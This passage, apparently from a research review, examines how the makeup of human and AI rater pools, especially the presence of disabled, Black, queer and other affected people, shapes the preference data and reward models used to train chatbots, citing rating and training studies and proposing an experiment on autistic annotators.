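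Annotation has moved from crowdworkers toward specialists. In the audit by Kunilovskaya and colleagues, crowdworkers did 46.7 percent of the tasks in papers from 2018 to 2021 but 25.0 percent in those from 2022 to 2025. The share of tasks done by people with specialized knowledge rose from 19.2 to 37.2 percent. Companies have moved in the same direction. In September 2025, xAI laid off about 500 annotators, many of them generalists, and said it would expand its team of specialists tenfold.

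Lambert says professional workforces produce the data for the most popular models, which raises questions about who these workers are and how their workplaces affect their judgments. Outsiders can't answer those questions by studying the data. According to Lambert, as of 2026 no open model had come with fully open human preference data and an account of how its makers collected it.

Experts are better judges of medical facts, but not necessarily of whether an answer is insulting. For HealthBench (2025), a test of health advice, OpenAI had 262 physicians write criteria for good answers, on communication as well as medical facts, and a model then graded answers against them. Some of the physicians may also be patients, but OpenAI chose them for their profession. Requiring professional qualifications narrows a pool further, since people whose disability or poverty kept them out of university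 are less likely to have them.

The latest written principles also rely on expert advice. When Anthropic published a new constitution for its Claude models in January 2026, it said it had sought feedback from outside experts and earlier versions of Claude, and that it expected to keep consulting people in fields such as law, philosophy, theology and psychology. In the announcement, Anthropic described these advisers by their expertise and did not name groups of people affected by Claude's answers. A philosopher it consults may well be disabled, but only by chance unless someone deliberately includes disabled people.

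### When the rater is a model

When a model judges answers, disabled people's views can be missing from its principles, its training text and the human labels that developers use to check it. Asking whether disabled people are among the raters makes little sense in this case, because the model belongs to no social group.

AI feedback has an advantage for small groups. If OpenAI's 40 contractors had included one disabled person and shared the work equally, she would have judged about one comparison in 40. A written principle about disability, such as the one from Collective Constitutional AI, can apply to every comparison with almost no extra work, and a developer could write a hundred more for other groups.

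The model still has to recognize the harm that a principle describes. GPT-4 gave a mild score to the line about autism, which disabled people found highly toxic. This suggests that telling it to avoid condescension would not have been enough. Newer models may do better, but developers can find out only by comparing the models' judgments with those of disabled people. Developers should also test whether a model can imitate absent raters.

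Developers usually check judging models against people. Zhang and colleagues tested theirs on 120 hand-labeled pairs of answers from PRISM, and it chose correctly 85.8 percent of the time on traditional versus secular values and 78.3 percent on a second set of values. That was adequate for an experiment that used the same judge throughout, but for a chatbot, this check can repeat the problem with screening annotators for agreement. If items about disability make up 5 percent of the test, a judge that gets all of them wrong can still score 95 percent. If staff without disabilities wrote the labels, a judge that makes the same mistakes as the staff can score 100 percent.

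Adding more AI raters is also a weaker remedy than adding more people. People have had different lives, so one annotator in a group of 40 may object to a remark that the other 39 accepted. Repeated runs of the same model will mostly make the same mistake, and their close agreement could make the developer more confident in it. Using models from several companies would help only if their mistakes differ, and the 21 models in Meta's study gave very similar answers.

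A model can't authorize a decision on anyone's behalf, so even a perfectly accurate model judge would not resolve the complaint about legitimacy. Disabled people can still have a say in such a system if they help write the principles or label the test items. In the cases that companies have described publicly, staff, specialists or a cross-section of the public have done that work.

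## Rating experiments comparing affected people with others

Adding affected people to a rater pool can change its verdicts only if they judge differently from the people already in it. Researchers can test whether they do by asking both groups to rate the same text.

### Disabled and non-disabled raters

In *Cold, Calculated, and Condescending*, Mahika Phutane, Ananya Seelam and Aditya Vashistha compared how disabled people, non-disabled people and language models rated 200 comments. The researchers labeled 175 of the comments ableist. They found many of these by searching Twitter and Reddit for posts in which disabled people called out offensive remarks. The other 25 either had nothing to do with disability or described someone's own experience of it, such as being unable to wear a mask because of a heart condition. The researchers recruited 130 disabled and 60 non-disabled people through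 Prolific, a website for finding study participants. Each person rated up to 10 comments for toxicity and ableism on a 10-point scale. Four language models, all now about two years old, rated every comment.

| Rater | Toxicity, ableist comments | Ableism, ableist comments | Ableism, other comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disabled people | 7.07 | 7.15 | 2.23 |
| Non-disabled people | 6.01 | 6.19 | 2.25 |
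| GPT-4 | 6.28 | 7.73 | 2.61 |
| Gemini | 5.32 | 5.49 | 1.78 |
| Claude | 6.50 | 8.23 | 3.62 |
| Llama | 6.91 | 7.34 | 3.21 |

On both scales, disabled people rated the ableist comments about one point higher than non-disabled people did. The two groups hardly differed on the other 25 comments, so disabled participants probably do not simply give higher scores to everything.

Some ableist remarks rest on a factual mistake that outsiders may share. One of the comments was "You can't have light-sensitive migraines if you're blind." A disabled participant explained that many people who are legally blind have some sight, and that vision is not the only cause of headaches. An annotator who didn't know this might think the comment was reasonable.

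The researchers looked for comments that disabled people had already complained about, which partly explains the gap. Their averages therefore don't show how often the two groups would disagree about ordinary chatbot answers.

Scores for single comments are also much less certain than the averages. The 130 participants rated 10 comments each, so a comment received only six or seven ratings from disabled people and about three from non-disabled people. The score of 9.67 for the line about autism making people smart is consistent with six ratings that total 58. About 27 percent of the disabled participants were autistic, so if the survey assigned comments at random, only one or two autistic people rated that line, and the other disabled raters were judging a comment about a condition they didn't have.

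GPT-4, Gemini and Claude rated the ableist comments significantly less toxic than disabled people did, and Phutane and colleagues found no significant difference between these models' ratings and those of non-disabled people. Three commercial toxicity filters, of the kind websites use to screen posts, gave much lower scores, averaging between 3.34 and 4.03. But asking the language models about ableism by name changed the result. Claude's average for the ableist comments was 6.50 for toxicity and 8.23 for ableism, well above disabled people's 7.15. A developer who uses AI feedback could therefore get quite different judgments from a principle against toxic answers than from one against ableist answers.

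Claude and Llama also overrated ableism in the 25 comments that were not ableist. One of these comments explained that a common word for people with dwarfism is a slur. Disabled people scored it 1.33 for ableism, while Llama scored it 6.0 and Claude scored it 6.6. A filter based on the models' scores might delete disabled people's explanations of what offends them.

Disabled people were sometimes more lenient in their explanations as well. One commenter prayed for God to take away someone's wheelchair forever, and Gemini called this "extremely malicious." A disabled participant thought people who say such things may just not realize that an injury or illness can leave someone permanently in need of a wheelchair.

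### Predicting the target group's ratings

In most datasets, few annotators belong to the group a text discusses or attacks. *Dealing with Disagreements* (Mostafazadeh Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran, 2021) argues that a majority vote then overrides the annotators with the most relevant experience. It cites a study in which annotators from communities discussed in gang-related tweets drew on their own experience and labeled the tweets differently than graduate students did.

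Their alternative was a model with a separate output for each annotator, which combines the predicted judgments only at the end. It matched or outperformed models trained on majority labels on seven tasks, and the spread of its predictions indicated which texts people would disagree about. However, it still labeled each text by a majority vote among the predicted annotators, so developers could see a minority's objections but the minority had no more influence than before.

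Fleisig, Abebe and Klein (2023), in *When the Majority is Wrong*, aimed to predict the target group's ratings. One part of their system identifies the groups a comment might harm. Another part predicts how offensive a given annotator would find the comment, from 0 to 4, using a short description of the annotator that includes age, race, politics and answers to a survey about online experiences. The system then predicts the scores of annotators who belong to the identified groups. If these are much higher than the majority's, a moderator can review the comment.

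The researchers trained this second part on more than 100,000 comments, each rated by five people. They tested the whole system on comments that members of the target group had rated. A model without information about the annotators missed the group's average score by 0.76 points. Adding demographics and survey answers cut the error by 22 percent, to 0.59. The error in predicting individual members' ratings fell from 0.89 to 0.73.

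An error of 0.59 is still large on a scale from 0 to 4, and the system often misidentified the target group. The researchers checked 100 comments by hand and found that the system had named exactly the right groups for 58 and at least some of the right groups for 81. A third of the groups it missed were racial.

The dataset also has no information on whether annotators were disabled. The system might correctly identify a comment as mocking blind people but have no scores from annotators known to be blind on which to base a prediction. The method can help a group that is outnumbered among annotators only if the dataset identifies some of its members.

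### Disagreement among raters and within groups

HateXplain, a dataset used to train hate speech filters, contains 20,148 posts. Three crowdworkers labeled each one as hate speech, offensive or normal. Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026) found in *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* that the three disagreed about 48.7 percent of the posts in the training set. For 42.6 percent of the disputed posts in the test set, annotators were split only between hate speech and offensive. That share is modestly higher than the third or so expected if disputes were spread evenly across the three possible pairs of labels.

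Carelessness probably doesn't explain most of these disputes. The crowdworkers had also marked the words that justified their labels. Among pairs who disagreed about whether a post was hateful or offensive, 58.2 percent marked mostly the same words. They had apparently noticed the same insult but judged its severity differently.

A model trained on the majority labels correctly classified 80 percent of the posts that annotators agreed on, but 58 percent of the disputed ones. When it misclassified a post that was borderline between hateful and offensive, its average confidence was 71 percent. Giving each of 106 annotators a separate output, as Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues had proposed, lowered the model's confidence when it was wrong but also reduced its accuracy on disputed posts to 54.5 percent.

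Like most hate speech datasets, HateXplain doesn't record who the annotators were, so nobody can tell, for example, whether Muslim annotators were outvoted on posts about Muslims, or whether any took part. Each post had only three annotators, and one who disagreed with the other two may simply have misread the post.

Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026), in *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, used only raters from the target group. They recruited 21 people through professional networks for Black people, queer people and women in AI. Six to nine members of each group judged 100 posts containing a slur that some in the group have reclaimed. They answered questions about each post, including whether a moderation system should report it as hate speech.

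The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 when people agree no more than by chance and 1 when they agree perfectly. Averaged over all questions, it was 0.21 for the b-word, 0.15 for the f-word and 0.06 for the n-word. Missing context was part of the difficulty. One reader took a post about wanting a "lemonade moment" as a reference to Beyoncé, while another saw no meaning in it. In interviews, participants also described different personal histories with the words.

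These figures give a rough idea of how many members a developer would need. If alpha is taken as the reliability, *r*, of one person's judgments, a standard formula gives the reliability of the average of *k* people:

*kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

To reach 0.8, the developer would need about 15 people for the b-word, 23 for the f-word and 63 for the n-word. Adding a single Black annotator to a pool would give a very unreliable idea of what Black people think about a post.

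A group whose members disagree can still differ from everyone else on average. Chance and colleagues compared their annotators with Perspective, Google's toxicity filter, which scores posts from 0 to 1. When annotators imagined that a Black person had written a post containing the n-word, the share who wanted it reported differed from Perspective's score by 0.42 on average, compared with 0.14 when they imagined an author who was not Black. Perspective's scores were thus close to the annotators' judgments of posts by people who were not Black, so the filter probably flags a good deal of Black users' conversation.

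The study can't show whether Black annotators disagree more with one another or with white annotators, because it recruited no one from outside the affected groups. Its participants also had connections to AI research, so their views may differ from those of others in their groups.

### Age, ethnicity and politics in chatbot conversations

Studies of abusive posts don't show whether groups also differ over ordinary chatbot answers. In *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026) tested this through HUMAINE, a project run by Prolific. They recruited 23,404 people in the United States and Britain from 22 demographic groups, defined by country, age, ethnicity and politics. Each participant chose a topic and sent the same messages to two unnamed models for at least three turns. Participants then picked an overall winner and compared the models on four qualities.

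The researchers ranked 28 models using a version of the Bradley–Terry formula that allows for ties and adjusts for the rater's age, ethnicity and politics. Rankings varied most by age. On average, a model's rank within an age group was 2.8 places from its overall rank, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Mistral's Magistral Medium came first among Americans aged 18 to 34 but tenth among Britons aged 55 and over. Many of the lower-ranked models were too close to separate, so small shifts in rank may mean little, but this applies to all three comparisons.

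InstructGPT's annotators, who seem to have been mostly young, may therefore have preferred different answers from the ones older people would have chosen.

HUMAINE can't show whether disabled people, gay people, religious minorities or people on low incomes have different preferences, because it didn't sample by any of these traits. It also didn't sample by gender or education. Its oldest group starts at 55, so it combines people who are still working with people in their eighties. If a user asks about moving a forgetful father into a care home, most members of that group are not the people affected.

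Few of the conversations would have tested how a model treats such people anyway. About 72 percent were requests for information, and common subjects included sports and cooking. When participants compared the models on trust, ethics and safety, 65 percent of the comparisons ended in a tie, compared with 10 percent when they chose an overall winner. The models may have been equally good, but someone asking for a recipe also has little chance to notice that a model is condescending about disability. Petrova and colleagues recommend specially designed scenarios for studying these qualities.

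### Studies in which demographics explain little

Other researchers have found that demographics are weak predictors of how a particular person will rate a text. *Who and What?* (2026) looked for annotator traits that predicted toxicity ratings in three splits of its data. Only two did so in all three, both non-demographic: whether the annotator was fine with seeing the item and whether they thought it should be removed. Both are so close to a toxicity rating that they don't explain much about why people disagree. One effect that appeared in at least two splits involved whether an annotator had been the target of toxic comments, so experience of abuse may matter even if broad demographic categories don't predict ratings well.

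In *Beyond Demographics* (2025), researchers trained Llama 3 to predict individuals' ratings from the text and the rater's demographics. For raters who were not in the training data, adding demographics barely improved the model's predictions over using the text alone.

The gains that Fleisig and colleagues reported are harder to interpret because they split their data by comment, so the same annotator could appear in both training and testing. Fewer than 9 percent of the combinations of demographic and survey answers belonged to more than one person, so the model may have partly learned to recognize individuals from their answers rather than how groups judge. But giving it an identifier for each annotator made its predictions worse, which Fleisig and colleagues attribute to the difficulty language models have with arbitrary labels. Race by itself gave an error of 0.88 for individual ratings,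 the same as the text alone.

Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, found that judgments were stable across groups. They collected about 23,000 judgments from 550 people, mostly in the United States and Britain, on everyday dilemmas, such as whether a manager who fears layoffs should admit this to a frightened team. Women chose the more empathetic action 41 percent of the time and men 43 percent. The figure was 42 percent in both the United States and England. Age made slightly more difference. People aged 18 to 34 chose the more empathetic action 47 percent of the time, compared with 41 or 42 percent in the older groups.

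These are averages over hundreds of dilemmas, so two groups could disagree about many of them and still have the same average. The dilemmas also concerned ordinary matters such as office rumors and a discounted trip to Iceland, so agreement between men and women about them is weak evidence that they would agree about a sexist joke.

*Are we chasing ghosts?* (2026), by contrast, examined texts in toxicity and hate speech datasets that had split annotators into opposing camps. It found that annotators' ethnicity and gender consistently explained part of the split, even when few members of a group had rated the texts.

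The two sets of findings are compatible, because a group can differ reliably from others on some texts even if membership explains little of the variation in ratings. In the ableism study, the gap in toxicity scores was about half a standard deviation. With equal numbers of disabled and non-disabled raters, a gap of that size would explain only about 6 percent of the variation in scores for ableist comments. If one text in 100 were ableist, disability would explain almost none of the variation across the dataset. A developer who looked only at the overall figure would conclude that it didn't matter whether any annotators were disabled.

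### Ratings that may not be preferences

Ghafouri and colleagues make the more basic objection that many ratings may not express a preference at all. They compared the ratings that the same person gave to two nearly identical items in PRISM or in PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated the harmfulness of prompts. The two ratings were at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale in 19.9 percent of pairs in PRISM and 35.7 percent in PluriHarms.

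One annotator rated the same exchange, a hello followed by a stock greeting, at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another gave a harm score of 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a reworded version.

Less consistent annotators gave harm scores about 13 points lower than more consistent ones. This helps explain why dropping the most inconsistent annotators flipped 18.6 percent of the majority verdicts on harm.

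The objection is serious for any conclusion that rests on a few ratings, such as the score for a single ableist comment. But it is a poor explanation for the average gap between disabled and non-disabled people's ratings, because random answers tend to hide differences between groups and would be unlikely to produce a gap on ableist comments but none on other comments.

Ghafouri and colleagues also found that annotators' demographics, ideology and psychological traits barely predicted how inconsistent they were. Screening candidates for agreement with themselves may therefore be fairer than screening them for agreement with a company's researchers. A disabled annotator who objected to the same remark every time would pass the consistency check. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that it is still unknown whether filtering by consistency produces better reward models.

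### Models that imitate missing raters

A developer with no disabled annotators could prompt a model to answer as a disabled person would. This would be cheap, and the developer could do it for any group, but the results so far are discouraging. *Demographic Prompting at Scale* (2026) reports that describing a rater in more detail can reduce a model's agreement with human ratings. The failure to generalize in *Beyond Demographics* is a bigger problem here, because the model has not seen any member of an absent group in training.

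Models imitating human raters also tend to answer too much alike. *The Ghost Annotator* (Lai, Urbinati and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research in which models prompted to play varied people gave less varied answers than real people did. Taubenfeld and colleagues found a similar lack of variety when they asked 25 models for advice. On dilemmas that split people about evenly, a model asked repeatedly recommended the same action more than 90 percent of the time on average. Agreement among ten different models never fell below 83 percent.

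The test is indirect because those models were giving advice, not imitating anyone. But if a model's imitations of 20 queer people were equally uniform, they would hide the kind of disagreement that Chance and colleagues found.

Fleisig and colleagues warn against replacing real members of a group with predictions of their ratings. They suggest using the predictions to find texts that need more ratings from a particular community. This is safer because a false alarm only takes a little of some raters' time, whereas a wrong predicted rating would go into the training data. It would still miss remarks whose harm the model doesn't detect, such as the one about blindness and migraines.

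### Recruiting more members

Lai and colleagues argue that recruiting more people from the affected group won't by itself bring models closer to that group's views. They tested four small Qwen and Llama models against offensiveness ratings of 4,554 online comments. The annotators came from many countries, and about 32 people rated each comment.

The researchers scored how unexpected each annotator's labels were given a model's predictions, and summarized each annotator by the spread of these scores. They built a similar profile for the model, called the Ghost Annotator, from cases where it chose a label that no human chose. They then ranked the human annotators by similarity to the Ghost Annotator and calculated what share of each demographic group was in the closest quarter. If group membership made no difference, each share would be about 25 percent.

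Men aged 18 to 30 from sub-Saharan Africa were the largest group in the pool, with 169 members, but only about 22 percent of them were in the closest quarter, compared with about 29 percent of women aged 30 to 50 from Oceania. For all four models, the men were the worst-matched of the ten groups and the women were the best-matched whenever the researchers built the models' profiles from three other datasets.

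This evidence is weaker than it first appears. About 37 of the 169 men were in the closest quarter, compared with the 42 expected from an even spread, and a difference of five could easily be due to chance. When the researchers built the profiles from the dataset these men had rated, the worst-matched group varied from model to model.

More importantly, Lai and colleagues used off-the-shelf models and did not train them on these annotators' ratings, so the annotators couldn't have influenced the models, however many took part. The result is a useful warning to developers who recruit a diverse group only to test a finished model. It doesn't show that recruiting more sub-Saharan Africans wouldn't help if a model learned from their ratings.

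### The burden on affected raters

Recruiting more affected people as raters can also harm them. Muhumuza and colleagues recommend that members of a community review hateful posts about it, but warn that repeated exposure to slurs and threats is psychologically damaging. They call for fair pay, voluntary participation, clear content warnings and mental health support.

Phutane and colleagues took several of these precautions. They asked about a hypothetical disabled person so that participants would not have to imagine themselves as the target. Participants could skip questions or leave at any time, and received up to $10 for a survey meant to take 15 minutes. Chance and colleagues gave people about two weeks for their task and encouraged breaks, but only 21 of the 54 who signed up finished it. Some may have found the posts upsetting, and others may not have had time to label 100 of them.

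Ordinary annotation can involve far more exposure. Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues used a dataset of posts from the social network Gab, in which 18 annotators had labeled an average of about 4,800 posts each. If only one annotator had been Jewish, that person would have had to read every antisemitic post for Jewish people to have a say on all of them.

A developer can avoid this by spreading the work among more people. Suppose 1,000 comments each need 23 ratings from the target group, as the f-word posts would, and nobody rates more than 10. The developer would need 2,300 raters, and paying them at the rate Phutane and colleagues paid would cost $23,000, less than 5 percent of Lambert's figure for a smaller contract for preference data. For a small group, finding 2,300 members willing to read abuse aimed at their group would be much harder than paying them.

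## Training experiments that vary whose ratings a model learns from

Differences between raters affect chatbot users only if those differences carry through training into the model's behavior. Researchers can test this most directly by training copies of one model on different people's ratings and comparing the results.

### Copies of one model, different raters

Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, collected ratings for such a test from 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. They took prompts about gender from existing test sets and had a chatbot without safety filtering answer them, sometimes with instructions to answer as an empathetic person or as someone who believes in patriarchy. One prompt asked why Australian women were "so aggressive and stupid." The chatbot accepted the premise and blamed the women's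 upbringing. Each participant rated five answers on a five-point scale for toxicity, emotional awareness and three other qualities, which produced 27,375 ratings of 1,761 answers.

Men had 18 percent lower odds than women of giving an answer a higher toxicity rating, which doesn't mean that they saw 18 percent less toxicity. Black and White participants hardly differed on toxicity, but Black participants had 44 percent higher odds than White participants of giving a higher rating for emotional awareness. Conservatives had 27 percent higher odds than liberals of giving a higher emotional awareness rating.

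The researchers then trained seven open models, the largest with 14 billion parameters, using direct preference optimization, which doesn't need a separate reward model. In each comparison, both groups supplied the same number of ratings. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, scored the trained models' answers for toxicity on a scale from 0 to 1 and for emotional awareness as either 0 or 1.

Models trained on women's ratings scored on average 0.035 lower on toxicity than models trained on men's. For emotional awareness, models trained on liberals' ratings scored 0.049 higher than those trained on conservatives', and models trained on White participants' ratings scored 0.046 higher than those trained on Black participants'.

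The result for Black participants looks odd because they had given the original answers higher marks for emotional awareness. One possible reason is that generous raters mark down fewer answers, so a model learns less from them about what to avoid. This would fit the other comparisons, in which the harsher group's ratings also produced the better score. Women were harsher than men about toxicity, and liberals were harsher than conservatives about emotional awareness. Another possibility is that GPT-4o-mini scores emotional awareness more as White participants do than as Black participants do. The models trained on Black participants' ratings may then have learned what those participants value and scored lower as a result. Two experts checked 50 answers and agreed with GPT-4o-mini's scores about 85 percent of the time, but settling this question would require Black judges.

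The gender comparison comes closest to testing the exclusion of an affected group. All the prompts concerned gender, some of the answers demeaned women, and the models trained on men's ratings had no women in their rater pool. The prompts did not make conservatives or Black people the group most affected. But Ali and colleagues compared an all-male pool with an all-female one, whereas a developer who noticed the omission would presumably add women to the men. If the effect is proportional to a group's share of the pool, a half-female pool would lower toxicity by about 0.018. On the same assumption, a group with an equally strong effect that made up 5 percent of the pool would change the score by less than 0.002.

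All three gaps were statistically significant, but they are weaker evidence about the groups than that suggests. The seven models learned from the same participants, so they are not seven independent samples of women or men. Only 138 participants were Black, and at five answers each they supplied at most 690 ratings of emotional awareness. A different 138 Black participants might have produced a different gap. Training models on random halves of the White participants' ratings would show how large a gap can arise by chance.

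The effects were also limited to the quality that people had rated. Training on women's toxicity ratings did not noticeably change emotional awareness, and training on liberals' ratings of emotional awareness did not noticeably change toxicity. People seem to see these as separate qualities, since about a fifth of the answers rated emotionally aware were also rated toxic. The cheerful line about autism could easily be another answer of this kind. A developer who asks annotators only about toxicity therefore can't count on the chatbot becoming less condescending.

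### Combining the ratings

People who rated the same answer disagreed in about 85 percent of cases. Ali and colleagues trained models on all participants' toxicity ratings, using five methods to handle disagreement. The table compares the resulting toxicity scores with those of the same models before training.

| Treatment of disagreement | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Keep every rating | −0.242 |
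| Average the ratings | −0.229 |
| Take the most common rating | −0.158 |
| Use one rater's rating | −0.146 |
| Keep only unanimous answers | −0.039 |

Keeping every rating reduced toxicity about 53 percent more than keeping only the most common one, which the researchers call majority vote. The difference of 0.084 is more than twice the gap between women's and men's ratings.

The researchers conclude that majority voting suppresses minority perspectives, but their results may instead reflect how they broke ties. With about three raters per answer and five possible ratings, answers must often have had no single most common rating. The researchers broke these ties at random, which made majority voting resemble picking one rater, and the two methods had similar results. Averaging also left only one label per answer, yet it did almost as well as keeping every rating. It may therefore be enough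 for a dissenter to shift the average, even if the model never learns from the dissenting rating itself. This works because a five-point rating records how strongly someone feels, unlike the either-or choices that most reward models learn from.

Other technical choices also affected toxicity more than the raters' gender did. Reducing the five-point scale to two options worsened toxicity by 0.044. When the researchers trained for both qualities at once, replacing direct preference optimization with a reinforcement learning method called GRPO worsened it by 0.139. The choice of raters mattered relatively more for emotional awareness. Training on everyone's ratings of that quality raised the score by 0.083, and the gap between training on liberals' ratings and training on conservatives' was 0.049, more than half of that improvement.

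If a group is outnumbered in the rater pool, a developer could reasonably conclude from this that it is better to fix the aggregation rule before recruiting new raters. That conclusion would not be reasonable if the group is absent from the pool.

### Auditing finished reward models

Other researchers have examined finished reward models for signs of whose views they match.

In *Reward Model Perspectives*, Elle (2025) gave seven open reward models 493 multiple-choice questions from Pew Research surveys of Americans. Elle converted each model's scores into percentages for the possible answers and compared these with the answers of 60 demographic groups. How closely the answers matched depended mainly on the model. But the order of the groups, from best to worst matched, tended to be similar across models, with an average correlation of 0.67. The models best matched Southerners with less formal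 education.

This match would be surprising if reward models simply absorbed their annotators' opinions, since most of the annotators in OpenAI's and Anthropic's published surveys had degrees. Part of the match could be an artifact of the method. A reward model that gives every option a similar score produces nearly equal percentages, which will be closest to those of whichever group is most evenly divided, whatever its members believe.

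Elle also tested the reward models on questions designed to reveal stereotypes. In one, a Christian and a Muslim run from a bombing, and the model must judge who planted the bomb. The right answer is that nobody can tell, unless the text gives more information. The reward models did worse on questions about disabled people than on those about some other groups, such as women. Describing a group in the prompt generally did not bring the models' scores closer to that group's opinions. Most of the data dates from 2024, so newer reward models may do better.

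Li, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Voices Are Rewarded Equally*, used PRISM, the dataset that links people's ratings to their backgrounds, to measure how often nine reward models ranked a pair of answers in the same order as the person who had rated them. The gap between the best- and worst-matched groups was 0.8 to 5.6 percentage points for gender, 3.5 to 8.4 for ethnicity and 7.8 to 16.1 for religion. The religious gaps are partly due to chance, because the highest and lowest results tend to be further apart when there are many groups and some are small. One model's religious gap of 10.1 points was not statistically significant.

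Li and colleagues suggest that the gaps may come from where annotators live, since companies tend to hire in places where many people speak English and wages are low. The developers rarely documented their annotators, so this is a guess. Better evidence shows that the comparisons matter in some way. Two reward models built on the same language model but trained on different comparisons had religious gaps of 14.9 and 9.9 points. But the two sets may have differed in their prompts and answers as well as in their raters.

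The researchers also propose a fix called FaRM. They had GPT-4o answer controversial questions as a member of various groups, then trained reward models to give all groups' answers equal scores while changing as little else as possible. In a reward model based on Meta's Llama, the average gap between groups fell from 5.5 to 3.1 points. But the model's accuracy also fell, from 91.6 to 81.8 percent on a standard test of chat answers and from 92.7 to 87.5 percent on safety questions.

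That is a lot to give up for a repair that adds only GPT-4o's imitations of the groups' judgments. Equal scores across groups are also sometimes wrong. If people in one group typically answer a question in a way that demeans disabled people, a reward model should give that answer a lower score.

In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) studied how 17 reward models handle African American Language, a variety of English spoken by Black people in the United States and Canada. They used automatic rules to rewrite 1,843 prompts into this variety, along with a better and a worse answer to each. The models' accuracy at identifying the better answer fell by 4 percentage points on average. For example, one model had correctly favored an answer that refused to reveal a partner's iPhone PIN. After the rules changed the question to "What my partner iPhone PIN?" and rewrote the answers,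 it favored the one that supplied a PIN.

All 17 reward models also scored the rewritten answers lower than the mainstream English originals. But the results were mixed for 2,365 pairs of texts that people had written or translated, with slightly more models favoring African American Language than mainstream English. Clumsy automatic rewriting may therefore explain some of the lower scores.

Mire and colleagues found little African American Language in the comparison datasets used for training, which could explain part of the drop in accuracy. They also point out that language models learn racial bias from their original training text. Both explanations are separate from a shortage of Black annotators. Even if every annotator were Black, a reward model would learn little about African American Language from comparisons between answers written only in mainstream English.

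### Raters or earlier training

These audits can't separate the influence of raters from that of earlier training, because finished reward models usually differ in both. The experiment by Ali and colleagues comes closer because it trained the same starting model on different groups' ratings. Earlier training therefore can't explain the gaps between groups, although chance still could.

In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) instead kept the comparisons the same and changed the language model on which they built the reward model. They had noticed a difference between two existing reward models that one developer had trained on the same comparisons. When scoring one-word answers to a question about the greatest thing ever, the model based on Google's Gemma scored versions of "Love" highest, while the one based on Llama scored versions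 of "Freedom" highest.

The pattern went beyond those two words. Across ten reward models, those based on Gemma tended to favor words about relationships, and those based on Llama favored words about individual achievement. The researchers found the same difference in the underlying language models before they were trained on comparisons, so the annotators can't have caused it.

More comparisons reduced the gap but did not always remove it. When Christian and colleagues trained their own pair of reward models on about 77,000 comparisons, the gap narrowed at first and then stabilized about a third of the way through training. In other runs, roughly 100,000 comparisons largely overcame the gap between Llama and Gemma. But reward models based on Alibaba's Qwen still differed from both after that many, and a pair that another team trained by a different method still had a striking gap after more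 than 630,000. The tests mostly used one-word answers, so they may not predict how a reward model would score a paragraph about autism.

The 5,475 toxicity ratings in the experiment on gender-related answers are very few by comparison. Ratings from a small pool can apparently shift a model somewhat, but they are unlikely to undo most of what it learned earlier.

After training a model on raw text, and before anyone compares its answers, developers usually train it to imitate example answers, a step called supervised fine-tuning. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) tracked how Llama and Qwen models answered 550 questions on subjects such as immigration and abortion as training progressed. When they fine-tuned a Llama model on real conversations with an OpenAI chatbot, its probability of taking a neutral position on immigration rose by 38 percentage points, mostly within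 the first tenth of training. When they used a set of artificial examples instead, neutrality barely changed and support for immigration rose by 15 points.

Training on standard comparisons afterward usually changed the models' positions less, though one method raised support on climate change by 27 points. Bhatia and colleagues attribute the small changes to the comparisons, in which the preferred and rejected answers tended to express similar values. When they paired answers that clearly disagreed, training on those pairs could shift the models' positions considerably.

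This fits the Meta study in which a model's ordinary answers were too similar for annotators to express their values by choosing among them. It also suggests that having autistic people write some of the example answers may achieve more than recruiting them to compare answers.

### The missing experiment

None of these studies removed an affected group from a mixed rater pool, trained a chatbot on the remaining ratings, and asked members of that group to judge the chatbot's answers to questions that affect them. *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* (2022) describes a useful way to set up the pools, with one of African American raters, one of LGBTQ raters, and a control pool with no members of either group. But the raters labeled texts for toxicity, which is closer to training a filter than a chatbot.

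The experiments on chatbot training also used small models and broad labels. Women agreed with one another about toxicity only moderately, as did men, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.38 for each group. Ali and colleagues did not compare disabled and non-disabled raters, so their results can't show whether training a chatbot on disabled people's ratings would change how it treats disabled people.

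Researchers could run such an experiment on autism. They would write several hundred questions about autism and as many on other subjects, and collect answers that differ clearly in how they talk about autistic people. Autistic and non-autistic annotators would compare the same answers. The researchers would then assemble equal-sized pools of these judgments, with 0, 5, 20 or 50 percent coming from autistic people, and train copies of at least two language models on each pool. They would repeat this with different randomly drawn annotators to see how much results vary when the autistic share stays the same.

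Autistic people who had not been annotators would then compare the chatbots' answers to new questions without knowing which chatbot wrote each answer. Non-autistic people would do the same. If autistic judges preferred the chatbots trained with more autistic annotators, but only on questions about autism, the missing judgments would probably explain the difference. If they saw no difference even between chatbots trained with 0 and 50 percent autistic annotators, earlier training probably matters more, or this kind of training doesn't pass on the annotators' judgments well.

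Making 5 percent of the annotators autistic is likely to change little by itself, so the experiment should include a second pool with the same share in which autistic annotators' judgments get extra weight on questions about autism. This would test whether a developer can help a small group without recruiting many more of its members.

The number of judges needed depends on the size of the effect. If autistic judges preferred one chatbot's answers 55 percent of the time, researchers would need about 780 independent comparisons for an 80 percent chance of detecting that preference. If the figure were 52 percent, they would need about 4,900. Ali and colleagues paid participants about $6,000 in total for 5,475 ratings, so a university team could probably afford to look for even the smaller effect.

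## User feedback in deployed chatbots and the people it omits

Developers choose their annotators, but feedback in a deployed chatbot comes from users who decide for themselves whether to rate answers. This leaves out people who don't use the chatbot and users who don't bother to rate its answers. Those who do give ratings can rate only the answers they receive, so they can't rate what the chatbot tells other people about them.

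### How a click reaches training

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that ChatGPT's training at the time combined several reward signals, including whether an answer was correct, whether it was safe, whether it was consistent with the company's Model Spec, and whether users liked it. OpenAI decided how much weight each signal got.

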